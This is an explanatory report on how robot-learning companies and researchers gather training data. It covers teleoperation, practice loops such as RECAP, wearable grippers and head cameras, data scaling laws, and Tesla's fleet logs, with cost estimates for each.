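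The resulting model could work on a kitchen or bedroom for 10 to 15 minutes. In one experiment, Black and colleagues varied the number of locations in the wheeled robots' data from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of training samples constant. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes.

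Removing the other robots' data made the model much worse, whether the recordings came from laboratories or homes. Removing the web data made no clear difference to the housework tests, but it made the robot worse at finding types of object that were missing from the robot data.

Physical Intelligence needed only 400 hours of data from the robot it wanted to use because it could draw on a much larger collection. But it had also paid people to record much of that collection.

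### How π∗0.6 learned from its own attempts

A model that only imitates people has trouble becoming faster or more reliable than they are. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, therefore had robots practise. They started with a model that had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and then used a loop that they call RECAP:

1. Train the model on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
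2. Let the robot attempt the task several hundred times. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an operator watches and takes over when the robot gets into trouble.
3. Train a second, smaller model, called a value function, to predict from any moment in a recording how many steps remain until the task is complete. Failed attempts carry a large penalty, so situations that often lead to failure get a low score.
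4. Use the value function to judge every action, and label it "positive" if it brought the robot sufficiently closer to success and "negative" if it didn't. Label all the operator's corrections "positive".
5. Retrain the robot's model on all the demonstrations and attempts, with the label as part of its input.
6. Run the robot with the label fixed at "positive", so that it favours the better actions. If it needs more improvement, go back to step 2.

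Step 4 relies on a quantity called the advantage. For an action at step t, it is

**A = V(t + 50) − V(t) − 50**

Here V is minus the predicted number of steps to success, and the 50 subtracted at the end is the number of steps the robot takes in the one second the formula covers. Suppose the value function predicts that 1,000 steps remain. If it predicts 900 a second later, the advantage is −900 + 1,000 − 50 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If it still predicts 1,000, the advantage is −50. In practice, the program rescales the values to lie between −1 and 0. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10%.

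This labelling lets the model learn from failed attempts, including the parts that went well, without learning to repeat the mistakes. It also marks the mistakes in successful attempts.

The next table shows how much practice each task needed and how much it helped. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, and the baseline is a model already trained on demonstrations of the same task.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts | Gain |
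|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds, without corrections | Throughput up 50% |
| Varied laundry | 500 s | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Espresso | 200 s | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 s | 600 alone and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled |

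These are large gains for a small amount of practice. Even if every espresso attempt had used the full 200 seconds, the attempts would have taken only about 47 hours in total. The trained robot then made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. With the boxes, throughput fell after the first round and improved only after the second.

In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, which it often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this improvement to the robot's own experience, without corrections, although their appendix also lists 658 episodes with corrections that they collected for this test.

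People still had to put the objects back after every attempt, judge the result and correct the robot when needed. The team found these corrections, a form of DAgger, useful for avoiding serious mistakes but not for improving speed, because taking over interrupts the robot and even experts do it inconsistently. On the T-shirt task, the robot became almost as fast as the experts, and it was hard for anyone to make useful corrections.

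Amin and colleagues built on several earlier methods that used human interventions. One of these, RaC, was designed for long tasks and adds recoveries as well as corrections to the training data. A recovery gets the robot back to a situation it can handle, while a correction shows it how to carry on with the task. Recoveries matter more as tasks get longer, because a robot that can undo an early mistake doesn't have to start again. AgiBot's operators record some recoveries by accident, but only after their own mistakes, which may differ from a model's.

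Other developers can apply the RECAP loop to different models. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapted it to humanoid robots for shops, using GR00T, a model with one part that interprets images and instructions and another that controls the robot.

### When robots practised and demonstrations worked better

A year before π∗0.6, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues at Stanford tried to get robots to collect their own training data, and concluded in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024) that it was hardly worth the effort. Their first method was to train a model on demonstrations, let the robot attempt the task on its own, add the successful attempts to the training data and train again.

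The group wanted to test this on laundry, but the clothes varied too much, so they switched to folding a single sock. Even with 250 demonstrations, the robot succeeded only about 30% of the time. It also needed an automatic way to tell whether it had succeeded, so the group trained a classifier on 200 demonstrations and 700 attempts that they had labelled by hand, but it was wrong in 10% to 20% of cases. Sometimes the robot folded the sock into a Z shape, which was hard to distinguish on camera from a proper fold.

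Next they had the robot hang an oven mitt on a hook. Success was now easy to detect, but the same model got worse over several hundred attempts in a day. The group suspected that handling slowly bent the mitt out of shape, since performance recovered after they left it alone for a few hours. About once every hundred attempts, the mitt also got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach, and they had to tie a string to it so the robot could pull it back.

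The final experiments used two real-world tasks with rigid objects, hanging up a roll of tape and putting a nut on a peg, and five simulated tasks. The study included more than 10,000 real-world trials and over 100 hours of autonomous data collection. Adding the robot's successful attempts to its training data usually raised its success rate by at most about 10 to 20 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. Further rounds of practice mostly produced little additional improvement.

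Across their study, Mirchandani and colleagues found that extra human demonstrations helped more than even ten times as much data the robot collected autonomously. On four of the simulated tasks, they compared models that started with two and with five human demonstrations. The three additional demonstrations tended to help more than adding as many as 100 successful attempts by the robot.

They suspect this is because a robot succeeds mostly in situations it can already handle, so its successes are repetitive and may show several inconsistent ways of doing the same thing. Demonstrations help most where the robot fails. When people recorded new demonstrations from the starting positions of failed attempts, the robot improved more than it did with the same number of randomly chosen demonstrations. Giving more weight to unusual moments in the robot's successes had mixed results, and training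 on its failures with reinforcement learning didn't close the gap either.

This result can be reconciled with π∗0.6 because the experiments differed in three ways. Mirchandani and colleagues trained a new model from scratch for each task, while Amin and colleagues started with a model that had already seen tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, so it needed to learn only the finer points of each task. Amin and colleagues also had people do the resets and judge success, which avoided the problems with the sock and the mitt. Finally, their method allowed the model to learn more from failures. When they gave the same data to two more standard reinforcement-learning methods, neither improved much on the model trained on demonstrations.

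But Amin and colleagues did not test whether the operators' time would have been better spent on more demonstrations. The T-shirt experiment shows that practice without corrections can make a robot faster. For the other tasks, though, some of the gain may come from several hundred expert interventions at the points where the robot was failing, which is the kind of human data that Mirchandani and colleagues found most useful.

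Both studies also depend on short attempts, lasting about 15 minutes at most. Three hundred attempts at folding a T-shirt take about 17 hours, even if each lasts the full 200 seconds. Three hundred attempts at a month-long project would take 25 years at a person's pace, though software agents could run many of them in parallel and perhaps much faster. A person or program would then have to judge all 300 finished projects.

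### π0.7: reusing attempts and failures

π∗0.6 needed a separately trained version for each task. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, combined what these versions had learned in a single model with about 5 billion parameters. Its training data included ordinary demonstrations, failed ones, operators' corrections, videos of people doing tasks, and the attempts that π∗0.6 had made while practising.

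A model that imitates all of this will copy the mistakes too. The team therefore labelled the robot recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the model is prompted for a fast performance with a score of 5 and no mistakes. Labelling recordings by operator had helped in a similar way with ABC-130K.

With these labels, π0.7 matched the specialised versions of π∗0.6 on the espresso, box and laundry tasks, and had higher throughput on boxes and varied laundry. It did worse without the labels or without the recordings of robots' earlier attempts, so those recordings were useful for training a model other than the ones that had made the attempts.

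Ai and colleagues also tested whether poor demonstrations are worth keeping. They ranked recordings of people folding laundry by quality and speed, then trained models on the top 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Models trained with labels kept improving as the team added lower-ranked recordings, while models trained without labels could get worse. In the cost formula, better labelling can therefore raise the usable share y without new recordings, but it also takes annotators' time, which raises m.

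Variety still mattered, since removing the most varied fifth of the robot data reduced performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

π0.7 can also learn some longer tasks without new teleoperation. The team had no robot demonstrations of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, and simply asking for it didn't work. A person could, however, talk the robot through the task one step at a time. The team then trained a model on these spoken instructions, so that it could give the robot its next step, and the robot did about as well as it had with the person. These tasks took up to five minutes.

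Another test measured how well skills carry over between robots. The team had recorded operators folding shirts with small, light robot arms only, then used π0.7 to fold shirts with a pair of much larger industrial arms. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten of the company's most experienced operators on their first attempts with the same arms. Those operators had an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots. This suggests that a company can record on cheap equipment and use the data on expensive equipment, at least for similar tasks.

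The success rate is often above 90% on familiar tasks, but roughly 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The dataset is so large that Ai and colleagues can't be sure which tasks are really new. The air fryer, for example, was missing from the company's own robot data, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in other groups' datasets.

Companies that need a more reliable robot still record demonstrations for their own task. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets them train its latest models on their recordings. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes customers recording demonstrations, testing the trained model, and using its failures to decide what to record next. Almond, a company that builds robot arms, spent four days on this process before its robot could smooth the edges of parts for its own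 assembly. A large general dataset has reduced the amount of new data such a task requires, and the customer now pays to collect what is still needed.

### Ambi Robotics: collecting data while sorting parcels

The cheapest robot data comes from robots that customers already pay for. Ambi Robotics' package-sorting machines, used in warehouses and postal facilities, gathered 22 years' worth of robot data over four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. These figures come from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) by Goldberg, who co-founded the company.

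If a year here means a full year of round-the-clock operation, this is about 193,000 hours, more than six times what the Beijing centre had delivered. The rate would be about one package every seven seconds. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Very little human work goes into each recorded hour, and the customer pays for the machine because it sorts packages. Tesla gets driving data from its customers' cars in a similar way.

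Goldberg argues that robots should enter paid work early, collect data there, and expand into related tasks. Ambi's own machines moved from sorting packages to stacking them. But they were useful from the start only because engineers had combined learned models with conventional methods, such as explicit calculations of how an arm should move. The price of an hour of data doesn't include the cost of that engineering.

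The data is also narrow. The packages vary, but the task and surroundings hardly do, so a robot probably learns less about housework from 193,000 hours of sorting than from Physical Intelligence's 400 hours in people's homes. A dropped package usually causes only a short delay, and the next one arrives seconds later, so a sorting robot can earn money and collect data while it is still making several mistakes an hour.

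## Recording people instead of robots

In wearable capture, people demonstrate a task for a robot by doing it themselves while a hand-held gripper, glove or head camera records their movements. The recording site needs no robot, and the largest collections have grown to more than a million hours. But the recordings contain no motor commands, so software has to work out what a robot would need to do.

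### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg, whose company collected data while sorting parcels, estimated in August 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. Robots need video paired with motor commands, and the largest such dataset reported at the time held about one year's worth, collected in under a year. At that rate, collecting as much training data for a general-purpose robot as ChatGPT had would take about 100,000 years.

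Goldberg blamed the slowness of teleoperation, saying in an interview for The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of work gives just eight more hours of data. That overstates the yield at the Chinese centres, where operators probably work five or six hours for each hour recorded.

A hundred thousand years is about 876 million hours. Someone reading day and night at 240 words a minute would read about 12.6 trillion words in that time, or roughly 17 trillion tokens. That is a believable size for a language model's training data, so the hundred-thousand-year figure is reasonable.

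Three months later, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a robot model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings, or 31 years. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, or about 59 years of recordings per calendar year. Its total had passed 500,000 hours by April 2026, so it kept up that pace. If a teleoperated robot yields about 7 usable hours a week, as estimated for the Chinese centres, matching Generalist's pace would take about 1,400 robots.

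At 59 years of recordings per year, one company would need about 1,700 years to close the gap. Several companies are now recording, though, and by August 2026 Dyna Robotics had trained a model on more than a million hours, or 114 years, of recordings. Strictly speaking, almost none of this counts toward closing the gap, because Goldberg was measuring recordings with motor commands. The new collections are large because their makers stopped requiring motor commands.

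A bigger problem with the estimate is that there is no obvious reason why a robot should need as many hours of recordings as a person would need to read a language model's training text. An hour of reading at 240 words a minute covers about 19,000 tokens, while a robot that chooses an action 100 times a second makes 360,000 choices in an hour. Comparing choices with tokens, instead of hours with hours, would shrink the gap almost twentyfold, but most choices are nearly identical to the one before. Goldberg thinks robots will need more data than language models because physical work is harder.

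Yao Maoqing, an executive at the robot maker AgiBot, has used both kinds of reasoning. In April 2026, he estimated that GPT-5 was trained on 100 trillion tokens of text, which a person would have to talk for ten billion hours to produce (Cheng, *After mass production, Agibot shifts focus to architecture and ecosystem*). In July, his estimate for robots was 100 times smaller. He expected 100 million hours of data to let robots follow open-ended instructions and succeed at common tasks 70% to 80% of the time, and he thought this could happen within two years, according to 董's report from a conference in Shanghai, *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*.

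Collecting 100 million hours of data would take 192 years at Generalist's pace, so meeting Yao's date would require about a hundred such operations. Yao runs AgiBot's data business, Maniformer, which benefits if customers believe they need a lot of data. His figure is ten times the 10 million hours estimated by the brokerage GF Securities and about a ninth of Goldberg's figure. Nobody has shown how to derive the right number, and robots have become reliable at some tasks with less than a thousandth of Goldberg's total.

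### From a hand-held gripper to robot actions

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Manipulation Interface*, described the gripper that made much of this possible. UMI, as they call it, is a 3D-printed pair of soft fingers with a trigger and a GoPro camera on top. The gripper's parts cost $73, and the camera and its accessories cost $298. The process works like this:

1. The collector films the room briefly, and software builds a map of it from the video.
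2. They do the task with the gripper. The camera has a very wide lens, and two small mirrors at the edges of its view show the objects from other angles, which helps the model judge depth.
3. Software uses the video and the camera's motion sensors to calculate where the gripper was in the room, and which way it pointed, at every moment. It measures how far the fingers were open from markers on them.
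4. If the team knows which robot arm will do the task, it discards movements that the arm couldn't make.
5. The model trains to predict the gripper's next movements from the images.
6. The team fixes the same fingers and camera to a robot arm, so that the robot sees almost what the collector's camera saw. The model predicts where the gripper should go, and the arm's controller moves the joints to get it there.

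The conversion from human motion to robot action happens between steps 3 and 5. Positions in the collector's kitchen mean nothing to a robot in another kitchen, so the software rewrites each one relative to where the gripper is when the prediction starts:

**Target at time t = P(0)⁻¹ · P(t)**

P(t) is the gripper's position and rotation in the room at time t, and P(0) is its position and rotation at the start. Multiplying by the inverse of P(0) gives the gripper's position and rotation relative to where it started. A gripper that slides from the 50 cm mark on a table to the 70 cm mark gets the target "20 cm forwards", and so does one that slides from 10 cm to 30 cm on a different table.

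With relative targets, the robot placed an espresso cup on a saucer with its handle to the left in all 20 trials. With positions measured from the robot's base, it succeeded in only 5, probably because the calibration between the two sets of coordinates was slightly off. Predicting each step relative to the previous one lets small errors add up, and the robot succeeded in 16 trials that way.

Timing also has to be converted, because a recording has no delay between seeing and acting, while a robot's camera, computer and motors all lag. Chi and colleagues measured each delay and sent commands early to compensate. Without this correction, the success rate at tossing objects into bins fell from 87.5% to 57.5%.

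Recording demonstrations with a gripper is faster than with some robots. In a 15-minute test, a collector recorded more than three times as many cup demonstrations with the UMI gripper as by steering a robot with a space mouse, a desktop controller. UMI was 48% as fast as bare hands. The test didn't include more intuitive controls such as ALOHA's, so UMI's advantage over a good teleoperation station is probably smaller.

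The grippers' portability may matter more than their speed. Three people took them to 30 homes, offices, restaurants and outdoor spots, and recorded 1,400 demonstrations in 12 person-hours. At 28 demonstrations a day, one of Google's RT-1 robots would have needed 50 working days to record as many, although its tasks were more varied. The model trained on the new demonstrations placed the cup correctly in 43 of 60 trials in two places that weren't in its training data, while a model trained only on the laboratory recordings didn't move towards the cup.

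The gripper doesn't record touch well. The squeeze of its soft fingers gives some indication of grip force, but it has no sensor for contact or slipping. Later designs, such as the ViTaMIn and exUMI grippers that *RUMI* (2026) cites, add touch sensors. *RUMI* itself gives haptic feedback to the person collecting data.

### From head-camera video to robot actions

A head camera leaves both hands free, so people can work more naturally than with a gripper. But the video is harder to convert, because nothing in it looks or moves like a robot. Goldberg had rejected ordinary web video. He noted that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, but that software can't reliably recover precise finger movements from flat images.

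Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, used imprecise estimates anyway. They had 20,854 hours of video, mostly from head cameras in homes, factories, shops and schools, and processed it as follows:

1. Software estimates how the camera moved and where 21 points on each hand were in every frame.
2. It calculates the wrist's movement relative to the start of each short stretch of video, with the same formula that UMI uses for its gripper. This removes the effect of the person turning their head.
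3. An optimiser looks for the joint angles that would put a robot hand in the closest matching pose, without bending any joint beyond its limits. The robot hand has 22 joints it can control.
4. The model trains to predict the wrist movements and joint angles from the images and a description of the task.

(Video of a computer screen poses a similar problem, since it shows what the clicks did but doesn't record the clicks.)

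The estimates were noisy, so Zheng and colleagues added more precise recordings from *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025), in which people did 194 tabletop tasks wearing Apple's Vision Pro headset. The headset tracked each finger joint during the recording, so nobody had to estimate the movements afterwards. EgoDex's 829 hours are only about 4% of the total.

The model then needed a little training to control the real robot's body. For each of 344 tasks, the team recorded about 30 demonstrations by people and 5 by a teleoperated robot, with matching cameras. These totaled 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. Finally, they trained it on 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each test task, or 20 for rolling up a shirt.

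Adding the human video raised average success by 54% over a model without it, on five tasks that included drawing liquid into a syringe. The video helped even without the 54 hours of matched recordings, and on most tasks it helped more than those recordings did alone. Each trained model had only about ten trials per task, but the effect is large. The hand estimates are imprecise, as Goldberg said, but this was less of an obstacle than he expected, at least for cameras worn on the head.

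### Variety of places and objects

RT-1 and DROID both suggested that variety matters more than quantity, but neither could test it cleanly. Cheap grippers made a clean test possible in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024), which recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

The researchers concentrated on two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its mat. For each task, they recorded demonstrations in 32 places, with a different object in each. They then trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these place-object pairs, and on different fractions of the demonstrations from each pair. Testers scored every model in eight new places with new objects.

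The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law in the number of pairs:

**Y = β · X^α**

Y is 1 minus the score, X is the number of pairs, and α is negative, so Y shrinks as X grows. An equation of the same form also fitted the results when only the places or only the objects varied. As the number of demonstrations grew, performance rose quickly and then levelled off at about 50 per pair, for example at 400 demonstrations with 8 pairs and 1,600 with 32, so it did not follow the same kind of law. With 16 or more places, recording several objects in each place hardly improved performance.

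Lin and colleagues therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible and recording 50 demonstrations with one new object in each. To test this, four collectors spent an afternoon recording two further tasks in 32 places. In new surroundings, robots trained on these recordings folded towels in 87.5% of trials and unplugged chargers in 90%.

Raising 90% to something a business would accept could require data from far more places. For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues' formula predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, about 37 times as many as the 32 that gave 0.93. They did not test this prediction, which is a long extrapolation from a curve with only six points. Six points were also too few to tell whether the curve levels off before reaching a perfect score.

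These results apply to one task at a time, so they don't show how much data a robot needs to learn new tasks. They do affect the price of a useful dataset. Recording for an hour in each of 40 kitchens is much more useful than recording for a week in one, but the collector has to find all 40 and travel between them.

Lin and colleagues also found that a model's prediction error on recordings it hadn't seen often didn't reflect how well it performed on the robot. They therefore relied on closed-loop tests, in which the model's own actions affect the inputs it receives next. Many of the later scaling results use prediction error because it is much easier to measure.

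### Generalist's half a million hours

GEN-0's 270,000 hours came from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. To measure what more data was worth, Generalist trained models on subsets of it, then gave each the same further training on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. It kept the two stages separate, using different people and places. More pretraining reduced prediction error on all 16. The company summarises the relation with a data scaling law:

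**L(D) = (D_c / D)^α**

L is the error in predicting the next action on a given task, D is the number of trajectories used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to that task. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would reduce the error by 21%, and halving it would take about 1,000 times as much. Some error will always remain, because people do the same task in slightly different ways and no model can predict which way they will choose. The formula ignores this and implies that enough data would remove the error completely.

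Generalist backed this up with tests on real robots, in which the evaluators didn't know which model they were watching. Success rates rose with more pretraining when each model had only 5.6 hours of recordings of the task. The best results, up to 99%, took more than 550 hours. Models with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving, but one with 1 billion soon stopped, much as Google's small RT-1 model had done poorly with the pooled data from other laboratories.

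Generalist trained its next model, GEN-1, on more than 500,000 hours of data from people wearing low-cost devices, with no robot recordings. The model then needed about one hour of robot data per task, much less than its predecessor. The table gives success rates in percent for the three tasks on which the company compared all three models.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
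| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |
| Average | 19 | 64 | 99 |

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining on human recordings, because the first column shows results for the same model design without that pretraining. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret, because GEN-1 had about twice as much data but Generalist had also improved the training method, added reinforcement learning and changed how the model runs on the robot. The figures are averages over only three tasks, so a fourth could easily change them, and Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 falls short of 99% on some tasks.

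Still, one robot folded 200 boxes in a row without help, taking about 12 seconds each, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0. Generalist suggests that recording people with wearable devices contributed to the speed, since people move faster with a hand-held device than when controlling a robot through a delayed video feed. That seems likely, though the company didn't test it separately.

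In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a robot could learn a task from one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The demonstration goes into the model's memory alongside what the cameras currently show, and the model acts on both without further training. Across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time. After ten small updates to its parameters, based on five minutes of recordings of the task, it succeeded 83% of the time.

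Generalist hadn't designed the model to learn this way, and it describes the tasks as simple and short. Even so, the result affects data costs, because a company that has already paid for a broad collection can add a simple skill with five minutes of recording, whereas GEN-0 used hours.

### A million hours of video

Zheng and colleagues also varied the amount of human video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. The model's prediction error fell by about the same amount each time the data doubled, and robots completed more of their tasks at each step up. *HumanScale* (2026) found the same pattern between 100 and 5,000 hours, and gives it as a formula:

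**L = a − b · ln(D)**

Here L is the prediction error after training on robot data, D is the number of hours of human video, and a and b are fitted constants. Each doubling of D lowers the error by b · ln(2), however large the collection already is. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours therefore lowers the error as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, so each added hour helps less as the collection grows.

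Robot tests support these curves, at least up to a few thousand hours. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the robot data and the amount of training fixed and raised the human video from zero to 7,831 hours in four steps. Success on four real tasks rose at every step, and the first quarter of the video already gave a substantial gain. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) also used closed-loop tests and found that variety in the video helped separately from its length, as Lin and colleagues found with grippers.

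The largest test so far is DYNA-2, which Dyna Robotics (2026) pretrained on over a million hours of head-camera video and no robot data. The company announced that success at manufacturing tasks had risen from 20% to between 80% and 90%. The 80% to 90% range applies to only one task, according to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, topicqueue's newsletter on the technical report. Across 14 tasks, the average score was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million.

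So a thousand times as much video raised the average by 33 percentage points. The average was still rising, but the last tenfold increase added only 8 points and took another 900,000 hours of video. Individual tasks can improve more suddenly than the average. The robot never turned a key in a lockbox with 100,000 hours or less, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million. Dyna designed and scored these tests itself. However, 27 of the 39 tasks in another set come from the public ABC dataset, so other groups could repeat part of the work.

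Figure, which makes humanoid robots, plans to record people in some of the 100,000 homes owned by the property company Brookfield. Figure's *Project Go-Big* also describes robots that learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone. A later model, Helix 2.5, scored 56% in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9% for the comparison model. This was a broader test than the UMI study, which used two new places, or Lin and colleagues' study, which used eight.

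### What an hour costs, and who records it

Wearable capture reduces two inputs to the cost formula. Equipment becomes almost free, since a $371 gripper that lasts 1,000 hours costs 37 cents per hour. The number of hours worked per recorded hour, m, also falls when people record what they are doing and nobody has to reset a robot.

Suppose m is 1.5, to allow for setup and checking, equipment costs $1 an hour, and 90% of recorded hours are usable, since about 90% of Lin and colleagues' demonstrations were valid. At American pay of $30 an hour, a usable hour then costs (30 × 1.5 + 1) / 0.9 ≈ $51, compared with an estimated $221 for teleoperation. At pay of $6 an hour, it costs about $11. At these rates, Generalist's 500,000 hours would have cost between $6 million and $26 million, and Yao's 100 million hours would cost between $1.1 billion and $5.1 billion. Software, management and finding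 new locations would add to this.

The work is different too. Goldberg calls teleoperation very tedious, whereas wearable capture can be occasional work at home or part of an existing job. For one collection, the company Mecka recorded 30,000 hours from 14,019 people, an average of just over two hours each. Such workers are easy to replace and may have little power to negotiate. A head camera also films relatives, colleagues and customers, who may receive nothing. Generalist's and Dyna's announcements don't give rates of pay.

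### Why companies still record robots

Figure's robots learned to navigate from human video alone, but learning to handle objects has generally required some robot data or a demonstration of the task. GEN-1 uses about an hour of robot data per task, and Zheng and colleagues used four hours of general robot data plus up to 100 demonstrations per task. They describe human data as a way to get more out of robot data, not as a replacement for it. Other companies use more robot data. Xiaomi trained a model on over 100,000 hours of gripper recordings, then on over 10,000 hours from various robots, while the Chinese retailer JD combined 53,000 hours of human video with 8,000 hours of robot demonstrations, as topicqueue reports.

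Physical Intelligence has evidence that models may need robot data before human video. It gave the same human video to models that had already trained on different amounts of robot data. Those with little or no robot data represented human hands and robot arms as unrelated, while those trained on a large and varied robot collection represented them similarly.

That appears to contradict the approach of Generalist and Dyna, which started with recordings of people and added robot data later. The most likely explanation is that a model needs broad data of one kind before it can use a small amount of the other. If so, a company can start with whichever is cheaper to collect. *HumanScale* supports starting with people, since human video sometimes gave a lower prediction error than the same number of hours of robot data.

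Compounding error is a stronger reason to keep recording robots. People wearing cameras don't make robots' mistakes, so their recordings don't show how to recover from those mistakes. 董 reports that Ma, a co-founder of Dyna Robotics, told the Shanghai conference that recordings of deployed robots failing and recovering are the most valuable kind.

Human video also seems to teach movement better than its effects on objects. *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) used the Mecka collection to train models that predict a video's next frames from the person's movements. It increased the data from 300 to 30,000 hours and measured separately how well the models drew the hands and the objects. The hands ended up almost exactly where they should be. The objects improved more slowly and remained much worse. In one example, the hands were correct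 but the sheet of paper they were folding had the wrong shape.

Adding more data is an inefficient way to improve even the hands. Models that also received a drawing of the person's skeleton did better after 1,000 hours of video than models without it did after 30,000. A training method that focused on the objects being handled helped somewhat with those, but a large gap remained. These models predict video and don't control robots, so a robot that can see its mistakes might do better than the results suggest. Even so, the results make it doubtful that a robot will learn how cloth or paper behaves just from more hours of video.

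Danfei Xu, who worked on *EgoScale*, made a similar point in Shanghai. People and robots differ in their joints, their viewpoint and the forces involved when they touch something, so models still need varied robot data. But Xu also pointed out that teleoperation misses human skills such as kneading dough or opening a door with an elbow.

The tasks in all these studies are short. GEN-1 folds a box in 12 seconds and packs a phone in about 15, and its runs of an hour or more repeat the same short task. One of the longest examples, the dishwasher task in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, took four minutes. The recordings are mostly short too, and clips in the Mecka collection average 94 seconds. A million hours of such clips contain no example of a decision whose effects appear a week later. Even if they did, GEN-1.5 has only 30 seconds of memory, so it couldn't connect the decision to its effects.

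## Tesla: driving data from customers' cars

Even a cheap wearable camera needs someone to wear it, usually for pay. Tesla doesn't have to pay drivers, because its customers buy the car, including its cameras and computer, and drive it for their own reasons. The car can save its camera footage along with the driver's steering, acceleration and braking, so each moment of footage comes with a demonstration of what to do. Sensor and control data that vehicles save as they drive is called a fleet log. In the cost formula, pay per hour is zero and the customer has already paid for the equipment.

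Some customers also pay for software that they help correct. Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and navigates while the driver watches and takes over if necessary. Lambert reports in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* (2026) that Tesla counted 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, a figure that includes outright purchases. When one of these drivers takes over, Tesla can get a correction at a point where the model was going wrong, which is the kind of correction that DAgger needs an expert on call to provide.

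*Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)* (Xue, 2025) concludes that a company with paying customers can collect data at no cost, or even at a profit, as Ambi did with its parcel sorters. But the product has to be worth buying before it works by itself. An owner can drive a car that doesn't drive itself, but a home robot that can't do the chores isn't worth buying. Xue therefore suggests selling home robots with a remote operator, who would supervise three to five robots at once and take over when one gets stuck.

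### The collection loop

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work until 2022, explained in talks in 2019 and 2021 how the company turns driving into training data:

1. Tesla sends a new model to customers' cars in "shadow mode". The model sees the camera images and makes predictions, but it doesn't control the car.
2. Small programs called triggers watch for unusual moments. A trigger might fire when the model's prediction disagrees with what the driver does, or when an object flickers in and out of the model's view.
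3. The car saves a clip of a few seconds around that moment and uploads it, if the owner has agreed to share data.
4. Tesla labels the clip. Software does much of this with hindsight, since it can use the end of the clip to work out what was happening at the start, and people check or add labels.
5. Engineers add the clips to the training data and retrain the model.
6. They send the new model out in shadow mode and repeat the process. When it does well enough, they release it to drivers.

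In 2019, Karpathy gave the example of predicting when a car in the next lane is about to cut in. The fleet sent clips in which this had happened, and software went back a few seconds in each clip and marked the car that was about to move, so nobody had to label it by hand. Tesla then ran the predictor in shadow mode, collected clips of its false alarms and misses, and trained it again.

The labels changed when Tesla moved to a single network that turns camera images into steering and pedal commands. Tesla released this network to customers in 2024. The driver's own actions can serve as labels for such a model, which reduces the work of labelling. But it's harder to select good training data, because people also speed, tailgate and roll through stop signs, and a model trained to imitate them will copy those habits.

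### Why Tesla discards most miles

Tesla's 2021 project to judge distance and speed from cameras, without radar, used 221 triggers and seven rounds of shadow mode. It produced a million clips of about ten seconds each. The clips total about 2,800 hours, slightly less than AgiBot World, but each came from eight cameras, and together they contain six billion labelled objects.

Tesla says on its safety page that its US fleet has over three million cars, which together drive more than 30 billion miles a year. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about a billion hours of driving a year. A dataset the size of the 2021 one would be roughly three millionths of that.

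Storage is one reason to keep so little. The 2021 clips took up 1.5 petabytes, about 540 gigabytes per hour of driving. Saving every hour at that rate would require 540 million one-terabyte drives a year. Heavier compression would reduce this a lot, but most of the driving would still be worthless for training. The model can already follow a car along a clear motorway, and another million hours of that would mostly repeat the first thousand.

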